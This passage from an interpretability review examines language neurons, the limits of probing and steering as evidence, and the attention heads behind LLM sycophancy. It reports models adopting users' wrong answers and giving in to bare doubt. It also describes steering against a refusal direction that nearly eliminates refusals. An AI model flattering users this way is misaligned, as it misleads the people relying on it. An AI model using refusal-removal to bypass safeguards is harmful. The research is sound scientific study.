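| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
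|---|---|---|
| 61 chosen by LAPE | 1% | 97% |
| 68 with a positive average | 15% | 96% |
| 68 with a negative average | 76% | 43% |

Changing LAPE's neurons was enough to make the model switch to English, but almost never made it switch away from English. Changing the neurons with negative averages was much more effective at that. This probably partly explains why English persisted in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment. It also weakens a suggestion by Tang and colleagues, who found far fewer neurons for English than for other languages and speculated that a model's dominant language needs fewer.

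The method selects the neurons whose activations differ most between languages, so the interventions change those neurons a lot. To check whether large changes alone explained the damage to the model's performance in a language, the study shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the choice of neurons mattered more than the size of the change.

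### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would measure ability and choice separately, for the same neurons in the same model. It should also use prompts in one language that ask for a reply in another, such as an English request for the German word for the opposite of "hot". Otherwise, it is hard to distinguish a neuron that responds to German in the prompt from one that makes the model write German.

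Researchers could use LAPE, CRANE and the distribution method to select equal-sized sets of neurons, and add random sets from the same layers. They would then replace each neuron's activation with its value on a matching prompt that asks for French. To measure language choice, they would compare the logits of "kalt" and "froid", the German and French words for "cold". To measure ability, they would make the same kind of replacement while the model answered multiple-choice questions in German, with the options labelled by letters.

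If a set of neurons controls the choice of language, changing those neurons should move the answer from "kalt" to "froid" but leave accuracy in German about the same. If the model needs them to understand German, changing them should lower accuracy in German more than in French. Changing LAPE neurons might produce only the first result. Le and Li would then be right that the model can understand a language without these neurons, and Gurgurov and colleagues would be right that the neurons help determine which language it writes.

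## Does reading or steering a signal show that the model uses it?

When researchers choose language neurons by their activity, they assume that a neuron that responds to a language also affects how the model handles it. They make similar assumptions about directions. If a probe can read a signal from the activations, they may infer that later layers read it too. If adding a vector changes the model's behaviour, they may infer that the model normally produces the behaviour through that vector. Experiments from 2026 provide counterexamples to both inferences.

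### Moving a readout without moving the answer

*Gathered, Not Admitted* tested whether being able to read a signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, shows that the model uses it. Each prompt contained a table that paired four languages with symbols, such as Japanese with K, followed by a short passage in one of those languages. To give the matching symbol, the model had to identify the language without naming it. The study read the signal with a *lens*, which uses a fixed linear map to turn the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranking of words, including language names.

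At layer 39, the study replaced activations with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language. The model switched to that language's symbol in 1 of 80 pairs when the study replaced the attention output, and in 29 of 80 when it replaced the whole residual stream. In both cases, though, the lens ranked that language much higher.

Counting switched answers can miss smaller effects, so the study also measured how far each patch raised the other language's symbol above the remaining wrong symbols. The attention patch raised it, but the change in the readout poorly predicted by how much. Replacing the residual stream, the attention output or a single head's share of that output moved the readout by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83 on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the residual stream increased the symbol's lead by 2.56, but replacing the attention output increased it by only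 0.44, and replacing the single head's share by only 0.35.

The model's answer still depended partly on the signal that the lens reads. After patching in the other prompt's residual stream, the study removed the lens's direction for that prompt's language, and the model then gave that language's symbol 19 to 46 per cent less often. Removing an equal amount along a random direction made almost no difference. However, the size of a shift in the readout doesn't show the size of the effect on the answer.

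A readable signal may also have no visible effect on a behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes "paper" gains and losses, which are still open, from realised ones. People take different risks in the two situations. A direction at layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones. But adding or subtracting it left the model's median bet unchanged at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly in both cases.

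This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering may have failed to change the signal. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome, steering towards "realised" raised the share it gave that label only from 14 to 20 per cent. Steering that barely changes the label can't show whether the model uses the distinction when it bets.

### Steering with unusually large vectors

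Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causal test for probes, because if steering along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that direction probably influences the behaviour. But a steering vector can influence the answer without recreating any state the model normally enters.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where an edit changes the state a model computes from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state, leaving the text itself unchanged. If the model computes from that representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80 per cent of test items in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared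 with about 2 per cent after edits along random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit was not just pushing the model towards one fixed answer.

Shih and colleagues then tested *function vectors*, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding such a vector can make a model perform the task even when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. They used one vector for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and another for translating English into Spanish in Llama. For comparison, they copied in the states from an unscrambled prompt at one layer and every later layer. In Qwen, steering with the vector produced 54 per cent of the effect that copying the states did, and in Llama it produced 82 per cent.

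However, these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the states for scrambled and unscrambled prompts. Steering by a normal amount had little effect, and copying in the real state at one layer produced less than 2 per cent of the reference effect. The vectors controlled the answer without recreating the state that an unscrambled prompt produces at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose the two cases because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common this is.

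### Rebuilding a coordinate and carrying its effect

Even if a direction matters in ordinary runs, the components that carry the effect of steering may not be the ones that normally produce the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore used EAP-IG to find two circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The *reconstruction circuit* lies before the layer where they measured the direction and rebuilds the coordinate along that direction. The *transmission circuit* lies after that layer and carries the effect of steering to the reply.

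For refusal, they measured the coordinate at layer 15. In the corrupted run, they gave the model the same harmful prompt but removed the refusal direction at every layer. Keeping only 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections at their normal values restored 98.8 per cent of the lost coordinate.

A separate experiment built on their test of 3,000 connections, in which the mean log-odds of refusal fell from 4.943 to −9.734. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then restored only the coordinate at layer 15, leaving the rest of the state damaged, the log-odds rose to 4.099. The share of the loss that this recovered was

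(4.099 − (−9.734)) / (4.943 − (−9.734)) = 13.833 / 14.677 = 0.942

The transmission circuit for refusal had 8,000 connections, about 4 per cent of the candidate connections. Steering against the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 98.4 to 3.1 per cent. The rate fell to 9.4 per cent when steering could act only through the circuit, and stayed at 98.4 per cent when it could act only outside the circuit. Steering only through a random circuit of the same size had no effect.

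For sycophancy, the direction came from replies written under paired instructions, one telling the model to be sycophantic and the other not to be. Another model graded the replies from 0 to 100. Steering lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7, and a transmission circuit of 2,998 connections gave nearly the same result by itself, 39.4. With that circuit blocked, steering left the score at 80.0.

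Rebuilding the coordinate took far more connections. The 3,000 highest-scoring ones seemed to rebuild it well, but they did not form complete paths from the input, and some fed directly into the coordinate. A circuit with complete paths and 14,656 connections recovered only 77 per cent of the coordinate, below the researchers' threshold of 85 per cent.

The direction matters less when an instruction changes the model's behaviour. The model's preference for a stored sycophantic reply over a stored normal one was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one. Replacing the coordinate along the direction with its value from the opposite-instruction run removed 30 per cent of this difference. Replacing the whole layer-20 state removed 81 per cent, and replacing everything in that state except the coordinate removed 48.5 per cent. A small circuit can therefore carry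 the effect of steering along a direction that explains less than a third of the change produced by an instruction.

### Why the corruption limits the claim

The figures of 94 and 30 per cent come from different comparisons, so they don't show that refusal depends on a single direction and sycophancy does not. In the refusal test, both runs had the same harmful prompt, and the only difference was that the researchers had removed the refusal direction from one of them. Any signal of harm that doesn't depend on that direction would have been the same in both runs, so the test could not measure its contribution. In the sycophancy test, the instruction changed, which could alter any part of the state.

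Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that their refusal circuit shows how the model recovers a coordinate they deleted, not how a harmful request normally produces it. They also note that the 94 per cent applies to one score at the end of the prompt rather than to full replies, that EAP-IG returns a high-scoring circuit but not a unique one, and that they studied only one model. Similarly, the transmission circuits show how steering affects the reply, not how the model behaves without steering.

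The sycophancy results changed considerably when the researchers chose connections by comparing the two instructions instead of altering the coordinate directly. Ablating 50 connections chosen this way lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating 50 random ones lowered it to 72.0. Yet the chosen 50 reproduced only 8.7 per cent of the change in the coordinate. Reproducing most of the behaviour from input to output took about 100,000 connections. With only those working normally, the score was 75.1, compared with 80.5 for the intact model.

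A comparable test for refusal would swap only the coordinate between runs on a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one, then measure how much of the difference in refusal disappears. Until someone does this, we know from the 94 per cent result that the coordinate can repair one kind of damage, but not how much ordinary refusal depends on it.

### Steering two kinds of agreement at once

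A direction can also control a behaviour without being specific to it. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. If the model agrees with one user that cats are better than dogs and with another that dogs are better than cats, it is probably following the user rather than a stable preference. Other topics were factual, such as whether the Earth is round or flat.

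Buchan took the model's average state before it disagreed, subtracted its average state before it agreed, and added the difference to the model's state as it ran. Agreement on the sycophantic topics, normally 93 per cent, fell by 89 per cent. Agreement with true statements, normally 96 per cent, fell by 14 per cent. A test that used only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

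The model's states differed between sycophantic and factual agreement. On a scale where 1 means two sets of states vary along the same directions, the two kinds of agreement scored 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same states. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both, so adding it could not reduce one kind without reducing the other.

This is partly because Buchan built the direction from agreement in general. A direction built from the difference between the two kinds of agreement might be more selective, and Buchan suggests that intervening on single attention heads might be too. The side effect also depended on the prompt. At half the earlier strength, steering reduced agreement with true statements by 3 per cent when the prompt described a casual chat between friends. With a neutral prompt, it reduced such agreement from 100 to 70 per cent.

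### Patching through an unused route

A direction may even change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always 0. Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5. The coordinate rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2, so the patch adds

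(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also give 5, so the network appears to store x along the patched direction, even though it never uses that direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the name task. They ran *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradients to find a direction that produces a chosen answer when patched. They searched the activations of one MLP layer and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

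| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "ineffective part" is the part that cannot affect the layer's output for the MLP layer, and the part that the name mover heads don't read for the residual stream. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without this part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. But the direction in the residual stream passed every test.

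Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact can succeed in layers where the model doesn't store it. This may be because the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit made with ROME, a fact-editing method, is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP layer, which could also work through such a route.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as real facts about the network. They argue that removing the ineffective part is a bad test because a genuine direction can fail it. When they removed that part from the third unit's direction in the small network, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8.

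This objection holds only if the remaining vector is left at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 once its ineffective part is removed, so this network can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues make two other objections, both about the experiments. The first is that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. The second objection, which is fair, is that each direction for a fact came from a single pair of facts and might not work for any others.

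Both teams' results suggest that GPT-2 does not normally use this MLP layer to track the order of the names. Wu and colleagues' search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream but only 4 per cent of the time in the MLP activations. The teams mostly disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect only when someone patches it.

### How common unused routes are

Ordinary patching can also create unusual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

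To see how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used distributed alignment search to make a model switch between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of route that pushed units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful switches came mainly through the planted routes. Checking how far the patched state lay from normal states did not expose these cases, and on this task two common distance measures did worse than guessing.

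In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most important directions, where about 30 per cent of successes on subject-verb agreement relied on such neurons. Searches that optimise a direction therefore need more scrutiny than simple patches. Liu and Chen's check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the planted cases that pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that combined normal values in an abnormal way, so the true rate of misleading results is still unknown.

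### What each test supports

A positive result on each test supports a different claim.

| Positive result | What it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or lens finds a signal | The activations contain the information | Later layers ignore it |
| A patch moves a later readout | The patched part affects that readout | The answer hardly changes |
| Adding a direction changes the behaviour | The direction can control the behaviour | It works only at an abnormal size, or changes other behaviours too |
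| A circuit carries the effect of steering | Steering acts through that circuit | The behaviour normally arises elsewhere |
| Restoring a coordinate repairs damage | The effect of that damage passes through the coordinate | Signals that the damage left intact also matter |
| Swapping a coordinate between two ordinary prompts changes the behaviour | The coordinate accounts for part of the difference between those prompts | Other prompts depend on other signals, or the mixed state activates an unused route |

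Swapping a value between ordinary prompts comes closest to showing what a model normally uses. Researchers can strengthen this test by changing what the model has to do next, as Shih and colleagues did, and checking that the edited value leads to the right new answer.

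## Which heads carry the user's opinion and which deliver the answer

Swapping a value between two prompts is most informative when the prompts differ only in the thing under study. This is difficult to arrange for sycophancy. In the Sydney example, adding the user's opinion also changed the answer, so comparing the two conversations identifies both the early head that carries the opinion and the late head that delivers the answer.

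### A late shift towards the user's answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven models of similar size, most with about 7 billion parameters. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's answer on 63.7 per cent of questions on average. This figure includes questions the models could not have answered unaided. Users who claimed to be professors had about as much influence as those who claimed to be beginners. First-person opinions ("I believe") had more influence than third-person ones ("they believe").

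To see at which layers the preference arises, the team used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if the model stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the right answer and the user's answer scored about the same in the early layers. Around layers 16–19, the user's answer pulled ahead if the user had given an opinion; otherwise, the right answer did. With the opinion present, the right answer never gained a clear lead at any layer, so this result doesn't show the model finding the right answer and then abandoning it, as Wang and colleagues suggest when they call the effect an override of learned knowledge.

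The team also patched the whole state at layer 32, the last layer, with the state from the run without an opinion. This reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent. The state at the last layer reflects everything the model has computed, so this test cannot show where the opinion entered.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the model answered correctly and the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on the residual stream and on individual heads to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. Probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, while only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, were highly informative. They then steered different parts of the network along the probes' directions. The table shows how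 often a correct first answer became a wrong second one.

| What they steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads halved the rate in Llama but lowered it by only 6 points in Gemma. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports limited steering performance from the probe direction, which fits the Gemma result better than the Llama one.

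Genadi and colleagues measured attention in Gemma while the model was writing its concession and its second answer. The informative heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own concession, such as "You are absolutely right", so some of them may reflect a concession the model had already begun to write.

Neither study could distinguish heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that deliver the answer, because the answer changed whenever the model was sycophantic. A head like the late one in the Sydney example would have passed both teams' tests.

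### Changing the answer without an opinion

Chen and colleagues solved this problem with a third prompt, in which the user gives no opinion but the model's answer still changes. They swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one and left the text of the options in place. The table applies their design to the Sydney example.

| Run | User's opinion | Option B | Option D | Model's answer |
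|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Sydney | Canberra | D |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | Sydney | Canberra | B |
| Label-swapped | None | Canberra | Sydney | B |

The model's answer changes from D to B in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run. B is wrong in the opinion run but correct in the label-swapped run, because the letters have changed. A component that delivers the answer should therefore matter when either run is compared with the plain run, while a component that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the comparison with the opinion run.

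The comparison requires questions that the model can answer correctly without relying on a memorised option letter. Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from science, medicine and engineering. They kept those that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the letters, or the texts, of the right option and each wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stated wrong opinion could reverse the model's preference on 32.8 per cent of these questions, and the team studied only those. Their results explain how sycophancy works when it occurs, but not why the opinion failed to reverse the preference on the other questions.

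### The opinion arrives before the answer

The team copied the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the label-swapped run, patching Llama had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on. In the opinion run, the effect began around layer 12.

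Information that leads to the sycophantic answer is therefore present at the last token about five layers before the model retrieves any answer. The logit lens misses it because it is not yet in a form that favours one answer over another. The opinion also starts to matter before retrieval in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where retrieval begins at layer 18, and in Gemma-2-9B, where it begins at layer 28.

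Patching one head at a time revealed two groups. Among heads before layer 17, the effects in the two comparisons were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26), but among heads from layer 17 onwards they were strongly correlated (r = 0.85). Chen and colleagues use the term *opinion heads* for the early heads that matter only when there is an opinion, and *answer-retrieval heads* for the late heads that matter in both comparisons. As in the Sydney example, probes on the opinion heads' output detected the user's answer only in the opinion run, while probes on the retrieval heads' output detected whichever answer the model went on to give.

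Patching a few opinion heads greatly reduced sycophancy. The team had selected only questions on which the model was sycophantic in the opinion run, so the rate started at 100 per cent. Replacing the outputs of Llama's four strongest opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run reduced it to 13.5 per cent. In Mistral and Gemma, patching ten heads reduced it to 18.6 and 23.0 per cent respectively.

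The team also set heads to zero, which removes anything else they do as well. The table shows the largest changes from zeroing any single opinion head. The two figures for a model may come from different heads.

| Model | Largest gain in accuracy with a wrong opinion | Largest loss in accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
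| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Zeroing a small set of heads together removed most of Llama's sycophancy and reduced its accuracy only slightly. This supports the view that a few heads cause most of the sycophancy, though the evidence is clearer in Llama than in the other two models, where more heads carry the user's opinion. The team ranked the heads for this test by zeroing each one alone, which may make the combined result look slightly better than it would on new questions.

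### What an opinion head carries

Chen and colleagues used three other kinds of prompt to test whether the opinion heads simply copy a letter or a word from the user's sentence. In the first, the model answered trivia questions in its own words, so there were no letters to copy. In the second, the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered. In the third, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element. The early heads' effects correlated with those in the original test at 0.85, 0.73 and 0.86, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same each time.

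The team then copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If the head carried the answer itself, this should make the first question's wrong answer more likely in the second prompt. Retrieval heads had this effect, but for opinion heads it was only about a fifth as large. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry mostly a pointer that works only within its own prompt. In the Sydney example, the early head would supply something closer to "the option the user named" than to "Sydney", and later heads would use this to find the answer.

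*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found similar late heads in four other open-weight models. The prompts contained a persuasive passage arguing for a wrong option. In Llama-3, the most important head was in layer 17. Replacing its output with its output on a neutral prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 47.3 points on average. Replacing only its attention weights raised that probability by 42.1 points. The head mostly copies the option it attends to, so persuasion works mainly by changing where the head attends.

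Sun and colleagues approximated the head's relevance score for each option as

score of option j ≈ q × c × kⱼ

Here q depends on the last token and is the same for every option, c is a positive constant, and kⱼ is the coordinate of option j's state along one direction. Since q was positive in the prompts studied, the option with the largest k gets the most attention. If Canberra's k is 2 and Sydney's is 1, the head copies Canberra, but a persuasive passage that raises Sydney's k to 3 makes the head copy Sydney. Earlier heads that attend to key words in the passage appear to cause such changes in k.

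In this formula, information at the last token can change only q, which cannot alter how the options rank. Yet Chen and colleagues found that an opinion at the last token does alter the answer. The order of the text might explain the difference. Sun and colleagues put the persuasive passage before the options, so the options' positions could take in information from it. When a user objects in a second turn, the options' positions cannot take in information from the objection because it comes later, so the opinion has to act through later positions. Moving the same opinion from before the options to after them would test this explanation.

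### Doubt without an alternative

A user can also object without suggesting another answer. When Chen and colleagues had the user say only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", different heads mattered. The early heads' effects correlated at only 0.27 with their effects when the user named another answer, and the two cases shared only four of their ten strongest heads.

Several of the other heads carried the original, correct answer after the user's objection, and restoring their earlier outputs helped bring that answer back. The team concludes that these heads suppress the correct answer. This is plausible, but probes and patching do not show it directly. A better test would measure whether each head lowers the correct answer's logit. The evidence also comes from only two models, because simply expressing doubt changed Gemma-2-9B's answers to only 12 questions.

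Genadi and colleagues used almost the same objection, so the heads they steered may be more like these than like opinion heads. If so, training a model to resist one kind of pressure may do little to help it resist the other.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reached what looks like the opposite result, that removing certain heads makes a model more sycophantic. The study covers twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts stated an answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" For each head, Pandey computed

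importance = ‖average output for wrong opinions − average output for right opinions‖

where the bars mean the length of the vector. A second ranking compared false and true statements that the model had to judge, a task the paper calls factual lying. Pandey then counted how many of the top √N heads appeared in both rankings, where N is the number of heads in the model. Chance would give about one.

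Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 appeared in both rankings. Across the twelve models, the proportion of top heads that appeared in both ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67. In seven models, many of the same heads also ranked highly when the prompt told the model to lie.

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Zeroing the shared heads shifted the model's preference for agreeing by 3.91 logits, compared with 0.61 for random heads with equally large output weights.

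Pandey interprets these heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong. On this reading, the signal is present even when a sycophantic model agrees with the user's error, but other parts of the network outweigh it. Pandey found some support for this by using the logit lens to compare prompts where the model resisted with prompts where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between them peaked before the last layer and then shrank, as it would if late layers weakened an earlier judgement. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the last layer, so there was no sign of a late override.

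The removal experiment is good evidence that the shared heads help Gemma-2-2B avoid agreeing with a wrong opinion, but weaker evidence that the model detects the error when it does agree. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the true-or-false test, so a model that scores 69 per cent may often agree because it fails to detect the error. Removing the shared heads also did not make the model worse at judging statements, so it must also have some other way to detect errors.

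The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B is also smaller when heads are ranked by their effects, as measured by patching. Pandey found that only 3 of the top 15 heads were shared under this ranking, compared with 21 of the top 32 when heads were ranked by differences in output. Three is still more than the roughly 0.2 shared heads expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, 10 of the top 15 heads ranked by patching were shared.

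### Enough but not needed in the largest models

In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey found 57 shared heads out of 5,120. Patching them restored 13.1 per cent of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, compared with 0.7 per cent for random heads. But replacing their outputs with averages had no clear effect on agreement. The result was similar in Llama-3.3-70B, a retrained version that agrees with wrong opinions much less often. Pandey concludes that at this size the shared heads are sufficient but not necessary, because other heads can compensate for their loss.

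Compensation would explain why removing the heads failed, but restoring 13 per cent of a difference is too little to call them "sufficient". The result shows that these heads can influence the answer but are not necessary for it.

Another of Pandey's tests comes closer to the usual meaning of sufficiency, though only in smaller models. Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads was enough to return agreement to its normal rate of 32 per cent. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, restoring one head raised agreement from 1 to 41 per cent, although the intact model agrees only 1 per cent of the time. A network with a single working head is so far from its normal state that this result is weak evidence of how Phi-4 ordinarily responds.

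### Why one removal lowers sycophancy and the other raises it

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Chen and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared to find the heads | No opinion and a wrong opinion | A right opinion and a wrong opinion |
| How they ranked the heads | Effect on the answer when patched | Difference in average output |
| What the model has to do | Give an answer | Say whether the user is correct |
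| Models in the main removal test | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Effect of removal on agreement | Falls | Rises |

The choice of prompts alone could produce opposite results. For example, head A might add 3 to the model's tendency to agree whenever the user states an opinion, and head B might subtract 2 when the opinion is wrong.

| | No opinion | Right opinion | Wrong opinion |
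|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Comparing right and wrong opinions finds only head B, because head A has the same output in both cases. (A real opinion head's output would also depend on which answer the user names, but this mostly averages out over many questions.) Comparing no opinion with a wrong opinion shows a difference in both heads. But replacing head B's output with its output from the no-opinion run makes the model agree more, so a search for heads that restore the right answer selects only head A.

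When the user's opinion is wrong, the two heads together contribute +1. Removing head A lowers this to −2, and removing head B raises it to +3. A model could easily contain both kinds of head, in which case the results of both experiments would be right. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion.

The effect of removing heads may also depend on the question. In Gemma, the shared direction favours words such as "none" over words such as "yes" and "agreed". Removing the heads that write along it could therefore make "yes" more likely without changing how the model judges the facts. This would greatly affect answers to "Am I correct?" but have little effect on a choice between B and D.

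Differences between models also matter, though they explain less. Zeroing the shared heads also shifted Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B towards agreement. In Qwen3-8B, however, it lowered agreement by 61 points, which the two-head example doesn't account for. That model normally agreed with every wrong opinion and judged statements no better than chance, so its shared heads probably weren't providing a useful error signal on these prompts.

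The studies most likely conflict because they selected their heads differently, though the wording of the question may also contribute. An experiment on Gemma-2-9B, which appears in both studies, could decide between these explanations. Researchers would take questions that the model answers correctly unaided, find both sets of heads by patching, and test each set on three tasks: choosing an answer, replying to "Am I correct?" and replying to "Am I wrong?" In the last task, agreeing with a mistaken user means saying "no".

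Instead of zeroing the heads, they would replace the opinion heads' outputs with those from a prompt without an opinion, and the shared heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a right opinion. The possible explanations predict different results:

- If the selection of heads explains the conflict, replacing the opinion heads should reduce agreement on all three tasks, and replacing the shared heads should increase it on all three.
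- If the task explains it, the same set of heads should have opposite effects when the model chooses an answer and when it judges the user's.
- If the shared heads merely favour "no" over "yes", replacing them should increase agreement for "Am I correct?" and reduce it for "Am I wrong?"

### Different kinds of sycophancy

Some heads carry the user's opinion and others respond to bare doubt, which suggests that sycophancy is more than one behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the models knew, and found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting average activations.

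In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Steering along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, and changed neither of the other behaviours by more than about 1 point on average. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are causally separable. However, this test can hardly show whether the two kinds of agreement are separable. Before steering, the model already agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering along a single direction for agreement in general would also have increased false agreement and left true agreement almost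 unchanged.

Tests on harder questions avoid some of this problem. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with misinformation from the user. Steering along the direction for false agreement changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as true agreement. In longer conversations, it made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns when steering along the direction for true agreement. These results make it more credible that the two kinds of agreement can be controlled separately, and suggest that a more selective direction could reduce the side effect that Buchan found on true statements.

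The directions for sincere and sycophantic agreement may still differ only because one represents true statements and the other false ones. That would fit Pandey's error signal and would not require separate mechanisms for the two kinds of agreement. The case for treating praise separately is stronger, because its direction was distinct from an early layer onwards. However, in Llama-3.1-8B, steering praise also changed agreement by 7.9 points on average.

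Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive: warmth, a wish for approval, and avoidance of conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations that put social pressure on it, with system prompts that described each kind of character. A grader who saw only the replies chose the right category out of five 57.8 per cent of the time. Probes on the model's activations distinguished the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

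This is weak evidence for three mechanisms, because the system prompts differed and a probe could detect which one the model had received. Probes were still 96.7 per cent accurate without those prompts, when only the situation suggested a motive. But they could have been detecting differences in wording between situations that involve flattery and situations that involve conflict.

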